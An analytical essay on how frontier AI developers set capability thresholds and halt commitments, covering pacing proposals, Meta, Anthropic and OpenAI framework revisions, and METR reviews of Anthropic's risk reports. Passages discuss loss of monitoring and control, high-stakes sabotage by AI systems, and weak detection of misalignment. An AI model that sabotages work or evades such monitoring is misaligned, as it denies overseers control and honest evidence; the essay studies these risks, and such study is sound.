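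*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) turns this into five principles for legislation. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Some of the principles would still allow a particular model to be stopped. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter commentary on the essay, government or licensed testers could block both releases and training inside the company. Capability thresholds would also block models whose abilities had grown without matching gains in safety and security. That would be a stronger consequence than the one in the leaked bill, which Anthropic had circulated weeks before.

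The most original proposal is a speed limit that would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve later ones. The company could use the model for safety and security work in the meantime. The wait would apply whether or not anyone found the model dangerous, so the company would gain nothing by understating the danger. It would still have an incentive to argue that a model was not significantly more capable, or to make many small improvements that never counted as a new model.

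Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, although its CEO, Amodei, recommended a wait at least four times as long if everybody had to observe it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) treats the difference as a sign of the commercial pressure on AI companies. The difference is unusually direct evidence for having rules set by someone who does not stand to lose from them. However, a shorter wait could be reasonable even without bias, because a company that waits alone achieves less while its rivals carry on. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen its wait. The company has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which he describes as a precaution and not a response to an incident.

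Even a 60-day wait may be too weak. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. These figures depend on the forecasting model, but they are well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

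### The AI Futures Project's plan

Members of the AI Futures Project set out a tougher domestic plan in August. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe four options:

- **A temporary pause:** Companies stop improving their best models. The government could enforce this by making them spend all their computing power on serving customers.
- **Minimum shares of computing power:** Companies spend perhaps 70 per cent on serving customers and 25 per cent on safety research, and publish nearly everything that the safety research produces.
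- **A cap on AI that does AI research:** Companies use only models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- **A maximum level of risk:** Outside assessors estimate the danger, and companies must stay below a limit such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month.

The plan reverses the usual order of a company policy by starting with a halt, which is simple to impose, and moving to finer controls as the government learns to run them. Along the way, the government would choose either the second or the third option. Lifland and colleagues regard the pause as a stopgap and would skip it if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away. They think the United States could require companies to slow down today with little preparation.

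The third option is Amodei's speed limit with a wait three times his upper figure and nearly twenty times what Anthropic adopted. Its proposers have no model to sell, which is one likely reason for the longer wait. Another is that they expect dangerous AI sooner than most people do.

They consider the fourth option the best if the government does it well. It resembles what Collman and colleagues want, except that outsiders estimate the risk and the limit does not depend on the benefits. It would reward a company for choosing a safer method even if that method needed ten times the computing power. The example limit of 1 per cent risk a month is less strict than it sounds, because it adds up to about 11 per cent over a year.

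### What a regulator can know

Regulators know less about a model than the company that built it, and they need the most knowledge to apply a rule that tracks the danger closely. An auditor can count the computing power that goes to customers without understanding what the model can do, but a rule based on that count slows safe and dangerous models alike. A rule based on an estimate of catastrophic risk targets the danger itself but depends on judgement, and Lifland and colleagues concede that this makes it more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

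Amodei's embedded evaluators would narrow the gap in knowledge, and he compares them to bank supervisors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that those supervisors work inside banks because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill, work among its staff and earn a fraction of what the staff earn may end up applying to join it. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but expects him to revise the proposals whenever they hinder Anthropic. The leaked bill left pacing out, which gave that suspicion some support. Cimino said pacing was left out because the ideas were still too new to put into legal language.

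Others would leave more to the companies. In October the White House and several leading developers published a voluntary joint commitment on frontier AI. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation but noted that it left some questions unanswered. This approach keeps the decisions with the people who know most about the models, but they would also lose money from a halt.

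### Countries that do not follow

A domestic halt achieves less if a rival abroad continues, which is one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a general pause. Lifland and colleagues answer that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese developers would have less advanced models to learn from and less to steal. That would reduce the disadvantage of acting first, but probably not remove it, since Chinese companies also do their own research. Amodei wants tighter export controls alongside his speed limit, so that the United States can go more slowly.

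The risk of being overtaken also limits how long a country could sustain a halt alone. That risk is a weaker objection to a wait of a few months if the country's lead is longer than that.

### A legal threshold can also be wrong

Legislators can set a threshold too high, and a statute is harder to correct than a company policy. Anthropic changed its rule about self-copying models a year after writing it, but Congress might take much longer. A threshold can also take effect too late. If a court can act only once the risk is imminent, the company will usually have finished the model by then, and somebody may already have stolen it.

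A high federal threshold does the most damage when it overrides lower ones. Amodei now says that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but doubts that careful work by developers can make superintelligence safe enough. Under such a law, a state could still set a lower threshold than Congress, and a company that stayed below both could still have to pay for harm its model caused.

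## Whether thresholds move when the consequence changes

If the prospect of a halt pushes thresholds upward, a company that makes its halt less strict should also lower the threshold that triggers it. Thresholds whose consequences don't change should mostly stay the same, and companies that promise to stop development should set more extreme thresholds than companies that don't. The argument would be weaker if a company made its halt less strict without lowering the threshold, or lowered the threshold but kept the halt unchanged.

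Successive versions of company policies are public, so anyone can check these predictions against the wording. In early 2026, Meta and Anthropic both rewrote their promises about stopping development, and at first sight their thresholds moved in opposite directions.

### Meta's second framework

In April 2026 Meta replaced the framework containing its "uniquely enable" test.

| | Version 1.1 (February 2025) | Version 2 (April 2026) |
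|---|---|---|
| "Critical" threshold | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario; or deployment could uniquely enable one, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk |
| "Critical" consequence | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| "High" threshold | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable any | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario |
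| "High" consequence | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |

The table fits the argument well. Meta gave up its bluntest consequence and, for most purposes, its narrowest threshold.

The threshold did fall. A model can contribute substantially to an attack without being essential to it, and "could" requires less certainty than "would". Meta also changed the baseline for a "net new" outcome, which now means one that nobody could bring about without general-purpose AI. The imagined Model B could carry out a software attack but had an equally capable rival. On a literal reading of version 1.1, Meta could therefore have rated it "moderate" and released it. Version 2 excludes the rival from the baseline, so Model B would be rated at least "high".

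Meta also added two outcomes about losing control of AI that were not in version 1.1. In one, the company can no longer evaluate whether a model is safe before deploying it, perhaps because AI development has sped up so much that new abilities appear faster than anyone can test for them. In the other, it can no longer monitor what a model is doing. Neither is itself a catastrophe, but Meta explains that it may not be able to foresee the harms that would follow, so it looks for the failure of the controls. These outcomes matter most for the new part of the "critical" threshold that covers development, because a company can lose control of a model that it uses only internally. Meta's top tier therefore now covers situations well short of a near-certain catastrophe.

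A scenario in version 1.1 covered an essential part of the route to a catastrophe, whereas Meta now tries to cover the whole route. This may make the threshold harder to reach, since a model that helps with a single step might be less likely to meet it, unless that step is the hardest one.

It is less clear how much the consequence changed. Meta's explanation of the "critical" tier is stricter than the label "Develop with mitigations" suggests. Meta describes the necessary limits on access to the weights as "functionally incompatible with continued active development". It promises to continue only once it has completed its risk assessments and has implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Under version 1.1, Meta could resume once it had identified adequate mitigations, so the new condition is more demanding on paper. But Meta's table of tiers is looser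 and allows development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

If Meta follows its table, it softened the halt and lowered the threshold, as the argument predicts. If it follows the explanation, it lowered the threshold while largely keeping the halt, which would count against the argument. Even on this stricter reading, the rule is more graded than before. A "critical" finding under version 1.1 always led to a pause while Meta investigated, but under version 2 Meta might never have to stop if it already has validated safeguards in place. The revision therefore gives the argument modest support.

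The "uniquely enable" wording that Meta kept is harder to interpret. It applies when Meta cannot mitigate the risk of deployment, so the narrowest trigger remains where there is no good alternative to stopping. But the development part of the same tier has a much lower trigger and the same consequence. If the severity of a halt determined the wording, we would expect both triggers to be narrow.

### Other explanations for Meta's revision

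Meta's move towards closed models could explain both changes. On the day it announced the new framework, Meta also published a safety report on Muse Spark, which runs in its own Meta AI service. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes how Meta tests Muse Spark before and after applying protections and monitors live traffic for unexpected problems. Meta could not monitor traffic this way for people running a downloaded model themselves.

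More effective safeguards are worth adopting at a lower probability of harm. With the invented costs used earlier, a developer that bears all the harm adopts safeguards at a 2.5 per cent probability of harm if they prevent a fifth of it, and at about 0.6 per cent if they prevent four-fifths. If a company stopped publishing its weights and its safeguards became more effective as a result, it could soften the consequence and lower the threshold for that reason, without either change causing the other.

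This explanation works better for the "high" tier than for the "critical" one. Meta always controlled its models during development, so closed release does not explain why it changed the rule for developing them. The "high" threshold moved less, since "significant uplift" and "substantially contribute" are similar standards. Meta also says the new standards apply to both open and closed models.

California's SB 53, which took effect three months before the new framework, may have had more influence. Version 2 has close counterparts to the law's test of material contribution, its treatment of rival models and its coverage of lost control. Meta's new whistleblower protections also use the law's phrase "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". These similarities don't prove that Meta took its thresholds from SB 53, but a company that must publish and follow a framework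 has an obvious reason to use similar tests.

Critics had also objected to the word "unique". Different people may have made the decisions too, since version 2 puts a Chief AI Officer and a Director of Alignment and Risk in charge of assigning tiers, whereas version 1.1 referred only to senior decision-makers. With several possible causes, one revision is not enough to determine how much the softer consequence mattered.

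### Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research

Anthropic seems to be a counterexample. In February 2026 it dropped its general promise to pause, mainly because it did not want to stop alone while competitors continued. It then raised the lowest level of automated AI research that triggers its safeguards.

Version 2.2 of the policy had two thresholds in this area, which Anthropic had separated in March 2025:

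- **Entry-level threshold:** A model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. Anthropic would then need ASL-3 security and a written case that it had reduced the risks from models pursuing their own aims to acceptable levels.
- **Acceleration threshold:** One year brings as much AI progress as two years at the average pace of 2018 to 2024. Anthropic would then need, at minimum, security against state-backed thieves, and it expected to need a written case as well.

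When Anthropic dropped the pause in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it removed the lower of its two existing thresholds, the entry-level one, and kept the higher acceleration threshold in similar words.

The consequence of crossing the acceleration threshold changed much more. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to specify the required safeguards before training a model that reached this level. Karnofsky doubted that the company could achieve the necessary security in time without pausing or nearly pausing, so in practice the threshold worked much like a halt. Under version 3.0, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and systematic assessments of its models' behaviour. Williams and Freund say the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, though Anthropic calls these public goals rather than "hard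 commitments".

The threshold stayed almost exactly where it was when its consequence changed from something close to a halt to a set of goals. Of the evidence in the two companies' revisions, this is the best against the argument that halt consequences push thresholds toward extreme outcomes.

Removing the entry-level threshold is weaker evidence, because a halt was no longer likely at that level. Anthropic had activated ASL-3 security in May 2025, so by February 2026 the main remaining requirement was the written case. Dropping the threshold saved little additional work, since Anthropic had already promised sabotage reports for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The timing still looks convenient, because Anthropic had reported two weeks earlier that the threshold was getting harder to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6, and it no longer had to make that difficult judgement about its newest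 models.

Version 3.0 also introduced a threshold for "high-stakes sabotage opportunities", which took over most of the entry-level threshold's purpose. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have both access to sensitive assets and a "moderate" capacity for independent action and deception. A system crosses the threshold once it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, even if it could not replace any researcher. Anthropic must then publish a report describing the risk and its monitoring. The sabotage threshold therefore has a mild consequence and probably comes earlier, as expected from the argument.

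Anthropic also kept some promises to delay, all of which depend on competitors. If it had or would soon have a model that crossed the acceleration threshold, and had clear evidence that nobody else would soon have one, it would delay as needed until it could make a strong case that it had contained the risk. It would stop waiting if it lost its lead. If every competitor with such a model could make a strong safety case, Anthropic would match their protections, delaying if necessary. These promises don't cover its thresholds for weapons or sabotage, so only its most extreme threshold can still lead to a promised delay. That fits the argument that halt consequences push thresholds toward extremes, although Anthropic chose this level before it softened the consequence.

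### Changes without a new consequence

Anthropic revised version 3.0 four times in less than five months, and three of those revisions changed a threshold but left the consequence essentially the same.

Readers had noticed that "compress two years of progress into one" could mean doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 chose the pace of progress, which is harder to meet because twice as much research effort does not necessarily produce twice as much progress. Anthropic said this did not significantly change the policy's substance, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the definition in its changelog.

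By version 3.4, in July, Anthropic had two ways to cross the threshold. One is for models to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", which requires all of the following:

- Progress is twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI.
- It is also twice as fast as the fastest extended progress that Anthropic has observed without such help, over at least three generations of models.
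- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Anthropic decided that AI tools would not cross the threshold if they merely offset a slowdown from other causes, because progress might then continue at the same pace without accelerating. For example, if the pace of progress would have fallen by half without AI tools but the tools kept it steady, AI would account for half of all progress without meeting the acceleration test.

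Conditions like these can narrow a threshold, but Anthropic added them after it had dropped its general promise to pause. Its conditional promises to delay could still have created some pressure, as could the outside review it must arrange when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model at this level. The simplest explanation is probably the one Anthropic gives, that the start of rapid self-improvement is hard to define. Some of the wording also makes the threshold easier to cross. Anthropic can act on progress it expects but has not yet observed, and it only has to find it plausible that automation is responsible.

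Most of the gap between the two policies' figures comes from what each one counts, so it doesn't show that the threshold fell sharply. Version 2.2 estimated normal progress at 35-fold growth in effective compute a year, or roughly 1,000-fold over two years. Version 3.4 uses ninefold growth a year as an example, which makes the doubled pace 81-fold. The older estimate included a threefold yearly gain from improvements after the main training run, while the newer example counts only computing power and algorithms. Without that gain, the older estimate would be about 12-fold a year, or 138-fold over two years. The remaining difference means little, because the newer figure is only an illustration.

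In May, Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons but kept the planned protections the same. To meet the threshold, a model previously had to give significant help towards a weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Now it must be able to replace scarce experts across the whole process of designing and deploying a weapon, but the weapon only has to be capable of damage comparable to COVID-19.

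A company that edits its thresholds this often will sometimes change a threshold and a consequence at the same time, even if the two changes are unrelated. This also weakens the evidence from Meta.

Anthropic also met an extreme threshold quickly. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November, less than nine months after version 3.0 took effect, the company disclosed in a filing for its share offering that it had met the acceleration threshold. It based this judgment on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress.

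### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" tiers

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards at "High" and a halt at "Critical", which allows a comparison between two consequences that the same company chose at the same time. A "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, whereas a "Critical" one could open up unprecedented kinds of routes.

| Danger | "High" | "Critical" |
|---|---|---|
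| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes a bottleneck to scaling attacks by automating operations or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from only a general goal |
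| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

The halt comes at a far more extreme level in every row. In biology, the two tiers also measure different things. A model could help any number of novices make known weapons without becoming "Critical", as long as it could neither help an expert create something new nor do the whole job itself. OpenAI would need strong safeguards for such a model, but its framework would not require a halt if those safeguards were inadequate.

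The speed test for self-improvement would also be met very late. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of how quickly a new generation of models might arrive, and that pace must last for "several months". If that means three months, the company could produce about three generations before meeting the test. A superhuman researcher could trigger a halt sooner, but the framework doesn't specify a test for recognising one.

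These differences fit the argument, but they would also appear if companies simply did more about greater dangers. Version 1.1 of Meta's framework and version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had the same pattern. Comparing tiers within a document holds the company and the date constant, but the severity of the danger still varies, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

Comparing companies on the same danger is more useful. For automated research, OpenAI's speed test requires five times the pace of 2024, whereas Anthropic's threshold requires roughly twice the normal pace. The consequence does not explain why Anthropic's figure is lower, although OpenAI has had the stricter consequence since February 2026, which appears to fit the argument. Anthropic already had the lower figure in 2025, when crossing it would probably have forced a pause, and kept it after the consequence softened.

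### Companies with and without a halt

The December 2025 scores from Stelling and colleagues cannot directly test the argument across companies. They measure how fully a company has adopted good risk-management practices, not how much danger it tolerates before acting, so a clear commitment to halt could receive a high mark whether the trigger was low or extreme. Stelling and colleagues also found that almost none of the companies had properly specified the capability levels at which they would pause development, which leaves few thresholds to compare. Meta fits the prediction, with a joint-highest mark for its commitment to halt and one of the narrowest triggers, but it is only one company.

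METR counts eight companies with a condition for halting development and four without, but several of the twelve can't be placed on a common scale. NVIDIA doesn't define its trigger, for example, and xAI's figures depend on a model's safeguards as well as its abilities.

Amazon is the easiest to compare of the four companies without a development halt. A model reaches its weapons threshold if it gives expert-level, interactive instruction that enables a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. This is at least as demanding as Anthropic's threshold in version 2.2, which required only significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds and carried a promise to pause. The argument predicts that the threshold with the promised pause would be more demanding. However, Anthropic expected to meet the required safeguards, so it may not have thought a pause was likely when it chose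 the wording.

Magic, the coding start-up, combines a low threshold with a halt. Once its models answer more than half the questions correctly on a coding benchmark called LiveCodeBench, it must have tests for dangerous capabilities ready or stop further development until it does. That threshold is far below a catastrophic level of capability, but Magic can avoid the halt by preparing the tests, which is a much smaller loss than giving up a model. The argument depends on how much a company expects to lose, and the presence of a halt in its policy is a poor indicator of that.

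Even if Amazon had a lower threshold than all six companies for which METR found conditions for halting both deployment and development, this would be only weak evidence that the consequence affects thresholds. If the consequence had no effect, Amazon would still have the lowest of the seven thresholds by chance one time in seven.

### A small sample

Only two companies provide a clear before-and-after comparison, and both changed many other things at the same time. Meta was releasing a closed model and adapting to a new law, while Anthropic reorganised its whole policy around public goals and risk reports. Neither company has published the drafts it rejected, which might show whether anyone proposed a lower threshold and withdrew it because of the halt attached to it.

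The wording fits a narrower version of the argument somewhat better. Companies seem willing to set early thresholds, such as OpenAI's "High" tier and Anthropic's sabotage threshold, when milder responses are available. But the extreme thresholds often remain, as with OpenAI's "Critical" tier and Anthropic's acceleration threshold. In the earlier calculation, safeguards similarly lowered the first trigger for action but not the trigger for a halt.

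Both revisions also weakened or qualified a halt, so neither is evidence of what happens when a company makes its consequence stricter. A company could attach a firm halt to a threshold that currently triggers only safeguards. If it kept both the halt and the threshold's wording as its models approached that level, that would be stronger evidence against the argument than anything in the 2026 revisions. If it soon added words such as "uniquely" or "end-to-end", with no new law or change in its products to explain them, the argument would have much better support.

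## Whether the consequence affects the judgement that a threshold was crossed

A company can make a threshold harder to cross without rewording it, by demanding more evidence before it says that a model has crossed it. Outsiders cannot see this in the policy, but they might see it in how the company tests its models and handles ambiguous results.

In an invented example, Ruth and Tom assess models for two different companies. If they judge that a model has crossed the threshold, Ruth's company adds safeguards, while Tom's halts. Both initially put the chance that a new model has crossed at 10 per cent. The model then passes a test that 80 per cent of models above the threshold pass, but only about 13 per cent of those below it. Ruth and Tom both raise their estimate to 40 per cent.

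Either company would lose 20 from a mistaken "no". From a mistaken "yes", Ruth's company would lose 5 and Tom's would lose 100. If C is the loss from a mistaken "yes", it makes sense to say "yes" once the probability that the threshold was crossed exceeds C/(C + 20). That is 20 per cent for Ruth and 83 per cent for Tom, so Ruth says "yes" and Tom orders another test. If the model passes a second, independent test, the probability rises to 80 per cent, which is still too low for Tom. After a third pass it is 96 per cent, and Tom says "yes" too.

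If Tom clears any model that fails at least one of the three tests, his false alarms fall from 13 per cent of harmless models to about 0.2 per cent. But he also clears 49 per cent of the dangerous models, whereas Ruth clears 20 per cent.

Tom has judged every probability correctly so far. He might also begin to read the evidence differently, for example by looking for faults in a test only when a model passes it. Outsiders would struggle to tell a high standard of proof from a biased reading, because in both cases they see only that Tom said "no".

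### Karnofsky's account of preparing for ASL-4

Karnofsky's post about version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy gives the fullest description of this pressure inside a company. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, began pushing for the change a month later, and led the rewriting. His account is an insider's, and it supports the change he argued for.

The ASL-4 requirements would have applied once a model crossed the next weapons threshold or the threshold for accelerating AI research. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance this would happen within two years. Karnofsky did not think the company could be ready by then without pausing or nearly pausing, potentially for years.

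Planning suffered because the goals were "daunting and abstract". Staff lost the urgency of the ASL-3 effort and had to choose between long shots and gradual improvements.

The same requirements put pressure on risk assessment. Staff knew that declaring either threshold crossed could be extremely damaging to Anthropic, because the policy would then require it to pause or slow down alone. Karnofsky saw little public benefit in return. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He says the old policy distorted this work daily, but he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

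If he is right, the pressure existed but did not change the outcome. He may not be the best judge, since he was under the same pressure as everyone else. He also gives no example of someone repeating a test or explaining away a result, so outsiders cannot check whether a particular decision would have gone differently.

The account also mixes self-interest with a real disagreement about policy. Karnofsky believed that a lone pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and that some rivals would treat it as an opportunity. Even someone with no stake in the company would be in Tom's position if they held those beliefs, because they would want very strong evidence before declaring a threshold crossed.

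Karnofsky expects people to find it easier to write honest risk assessments when their conclusions have less drastic consequences. Version 3.0 introduced regular Risk Reports, which describe the current level of risk, whatever it is. He says that under the old policy, the people writing these reports would constantly have had to argue that a model was below a threshold or that its safeguards met the matching standard.

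### The zone of ambiguity

The consequence can influence a judgement most when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected, and biology is its main example of what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models know enough biology to pass most of the tests that are quick and easy to run, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high, because a model that answers questions well may not be able to get a novice through months of laboratory work.

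In this zone, whether a model counts as having crossed the threshold depends on the burden of proof. Every model in the zone counts as having crossed if the company must show that it is safe, and none does if somebody must show that it is dangerous. For Ruth and Tom, the zone runs from 20 to 83 per cent, and they would give opposite answers about any model in that range.

Anthropic tried to narrow the zone by supporting an extensive trial in a wet lab, where people handle real biological materials. Karnofsky describes a well-resourced randomised controlled trial, which assigns people to groups by chance and compares the groups. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the results "remain ambiguous", partly because more powerful models are available by the time such long studies finish.

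That delay makes a trial much more useful as a warning about the current model than as reassurance. If last year's model helped novices a great deal, this year's stronger model very probably would too, but it might help them even if last year's made no difference. A company that waits for laboratory evidence before saying that the threshold was crossed may therefore always be waiting for results about a model it has already replaced.

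Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, later described the evidence in stronger terms when he defended the company in October 2026 against a critic who had listed its failings. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his reply, in which he says that Anthropic has very strong biological safeguards because it has seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials". He adds that it has blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons.

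Both descriptions may be accurate. They were made eight months apart, and Amodei may have been referring to other trials or newer models. But in February Anthropic was explaining why it would no longer promise to pause, and ambiguous evidence helped its case. In October Amodei was listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, so it helped him to describe the evidence as worrying. The safeguards were already in place by then, so calling the results concerning did not commit the company to anything new.

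### The staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6

In the best-documented judgement of this kind, Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold for AI research. The model had reached the top of the scale on most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so those tests could no longer show that it was below the threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members instead.

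METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey's most important question, which was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven of the 16 participants chose the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted the other five and afterwards reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

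One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but it had counted the missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) rated this error as significant in the original version of its review. To be accurate, Anthropic would have had to report that fifteen people put the chance below 50 per cent, some of them only after a follow-up, and that one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

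METR also had objections to the way Anthropic designed and used the survey:

| Feature of the survey | METR's objection | METR's rating |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest possible answer is "<50%" | It covers everything from no chance to almost even odds | Significant |
| Staff judge how much AI can do of their own work | METR's earlier trials with software developers suggest that people judge this poorly | Significant |
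| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk | People may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation | Minor |
| The survey says that it will help to rule ASL-4 in or out, and one heading refers to capabilities "we don't expect to see" | The wording may lead people to understate what the model can do | Minor |
| There were 16 respondents | The sample is small | Minor |

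The range of answers offered is probably the worst of these problems. Sixteen people who each thought there was a 45 per cent chance would have produced the same result as sixteen who thought there was none. Under version 2.2 of the policy, which still applied, doubt about whether a threshold had been crossed counted as a crossing. The survey could not have removed that doubt even if everyone had chosen the lowest answer.

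Selective follow-up can distort a survey even if nobody is pressured. Some people will misread a question and overstate how capable they think the model is, while others will understate it. If a company checks only the alarming answers, it corrects only the overstatements. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed the five respondents strongly, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

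METR also thought the survey asked about too narrow a danger. AI systems could speed up research enormously without fully automating it, for example by doing all the engineering, running every experiment and analysing the results while people still chose the direction of research.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but largely for reasons outside the report. METR had tested the model itself, and the public had used it for months without any credible account of it automating a dangerous field of research. If METR had relied on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic therefore seems to have reached the right answer from evidence that could not support it. This is a concern because Anthropic might have cleared a more capable model using the same survey.

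It is harder to say whether the prospect of a halt contributed to this. If the model had crossed the entry-level threshold, the policy would have required little more than a written argument, and the pressure Karnofsky describes applied to higher thresholds. But the survey was called "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and ASL-4 was the standard that seemed to require a pause. Some respondents may have thought that a "yes" would have much more serious consequences than the policy prescribed. Haste or a wish for a clean result could also explain the survey's faults.

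METR's suggested fixes to the survey are easy to make. Anthropic could survey more staff, use neutral wording, report how long each respondent had used the model, and let respondents give any percentage, or at least add an option such as "<1%". It could also track figures that don't depend on anyone's impressions, such as how quickly its algorithms become more efficient.

### METR's October review

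By the time of its second Risk Report, in August 2026, Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause. If Karnofsky was right, the company should have found it easier to admit to higher risk, and to some extent it did. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document, notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction. Its models had also become much more capable since February, which could explain the change even if the company had become no more candid.

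In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the report that the risk of catastrophic harm was low in July, though only as a best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

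They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This is the more serious criticism, because a method that would probably give a "low" rating whether or not the danger existed provides little evidence either way. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring of models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

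The claim that risk is low because a model's capabilities are limited is an inability argument, and it weakens with each stronger model. Anthropic might then have to rely on safeguards that the reviewers found less convincing, at about the time when admitting to higher risk would harm the company most.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the quality of its arguments but had little means of checking its claims independently. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions after hearing its comments.

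### Just under a factor of two

METR had much better access when it examined automated research. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially. Such an evaluator loses nothing directly if a threshold turns out to have been crossed.

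METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The dispute was about whether AI had doubled the pace of progress, and the evidence was very close to that threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's published August report described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached "a factor of 2". In the version METR read, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic suspected that this was an overestimate, but thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. Using numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative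 than "less than two".

No one could measure the pace precisely enough to settle this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR later estimated the pace for October at about two, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. The result also depends on which models an assessor counts. With only released models, an assessor can argue that the pace has hardly changed apart from one jump, but including Anthropic's internal models gives an acceleration of about 1.9.

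Staff impressions are also hard to convert into a verdict on whether the threshold was crossed. In an internal poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated roughly four times as much output, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why this may not mean more than a doubling of overall progress. A model's overall capability depends on better algorithms and on computing power. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, where labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times.

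Fourfold output would therefore be at the bottom of the range the threshold requires. Cotra thinks the labour speed-up now has to be even higher, perhaps tenfold, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. An assessor could honestly put Anthropic on either side of the threshold by changing one of these assumptions. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the published version that Anthropic had already crossed it.

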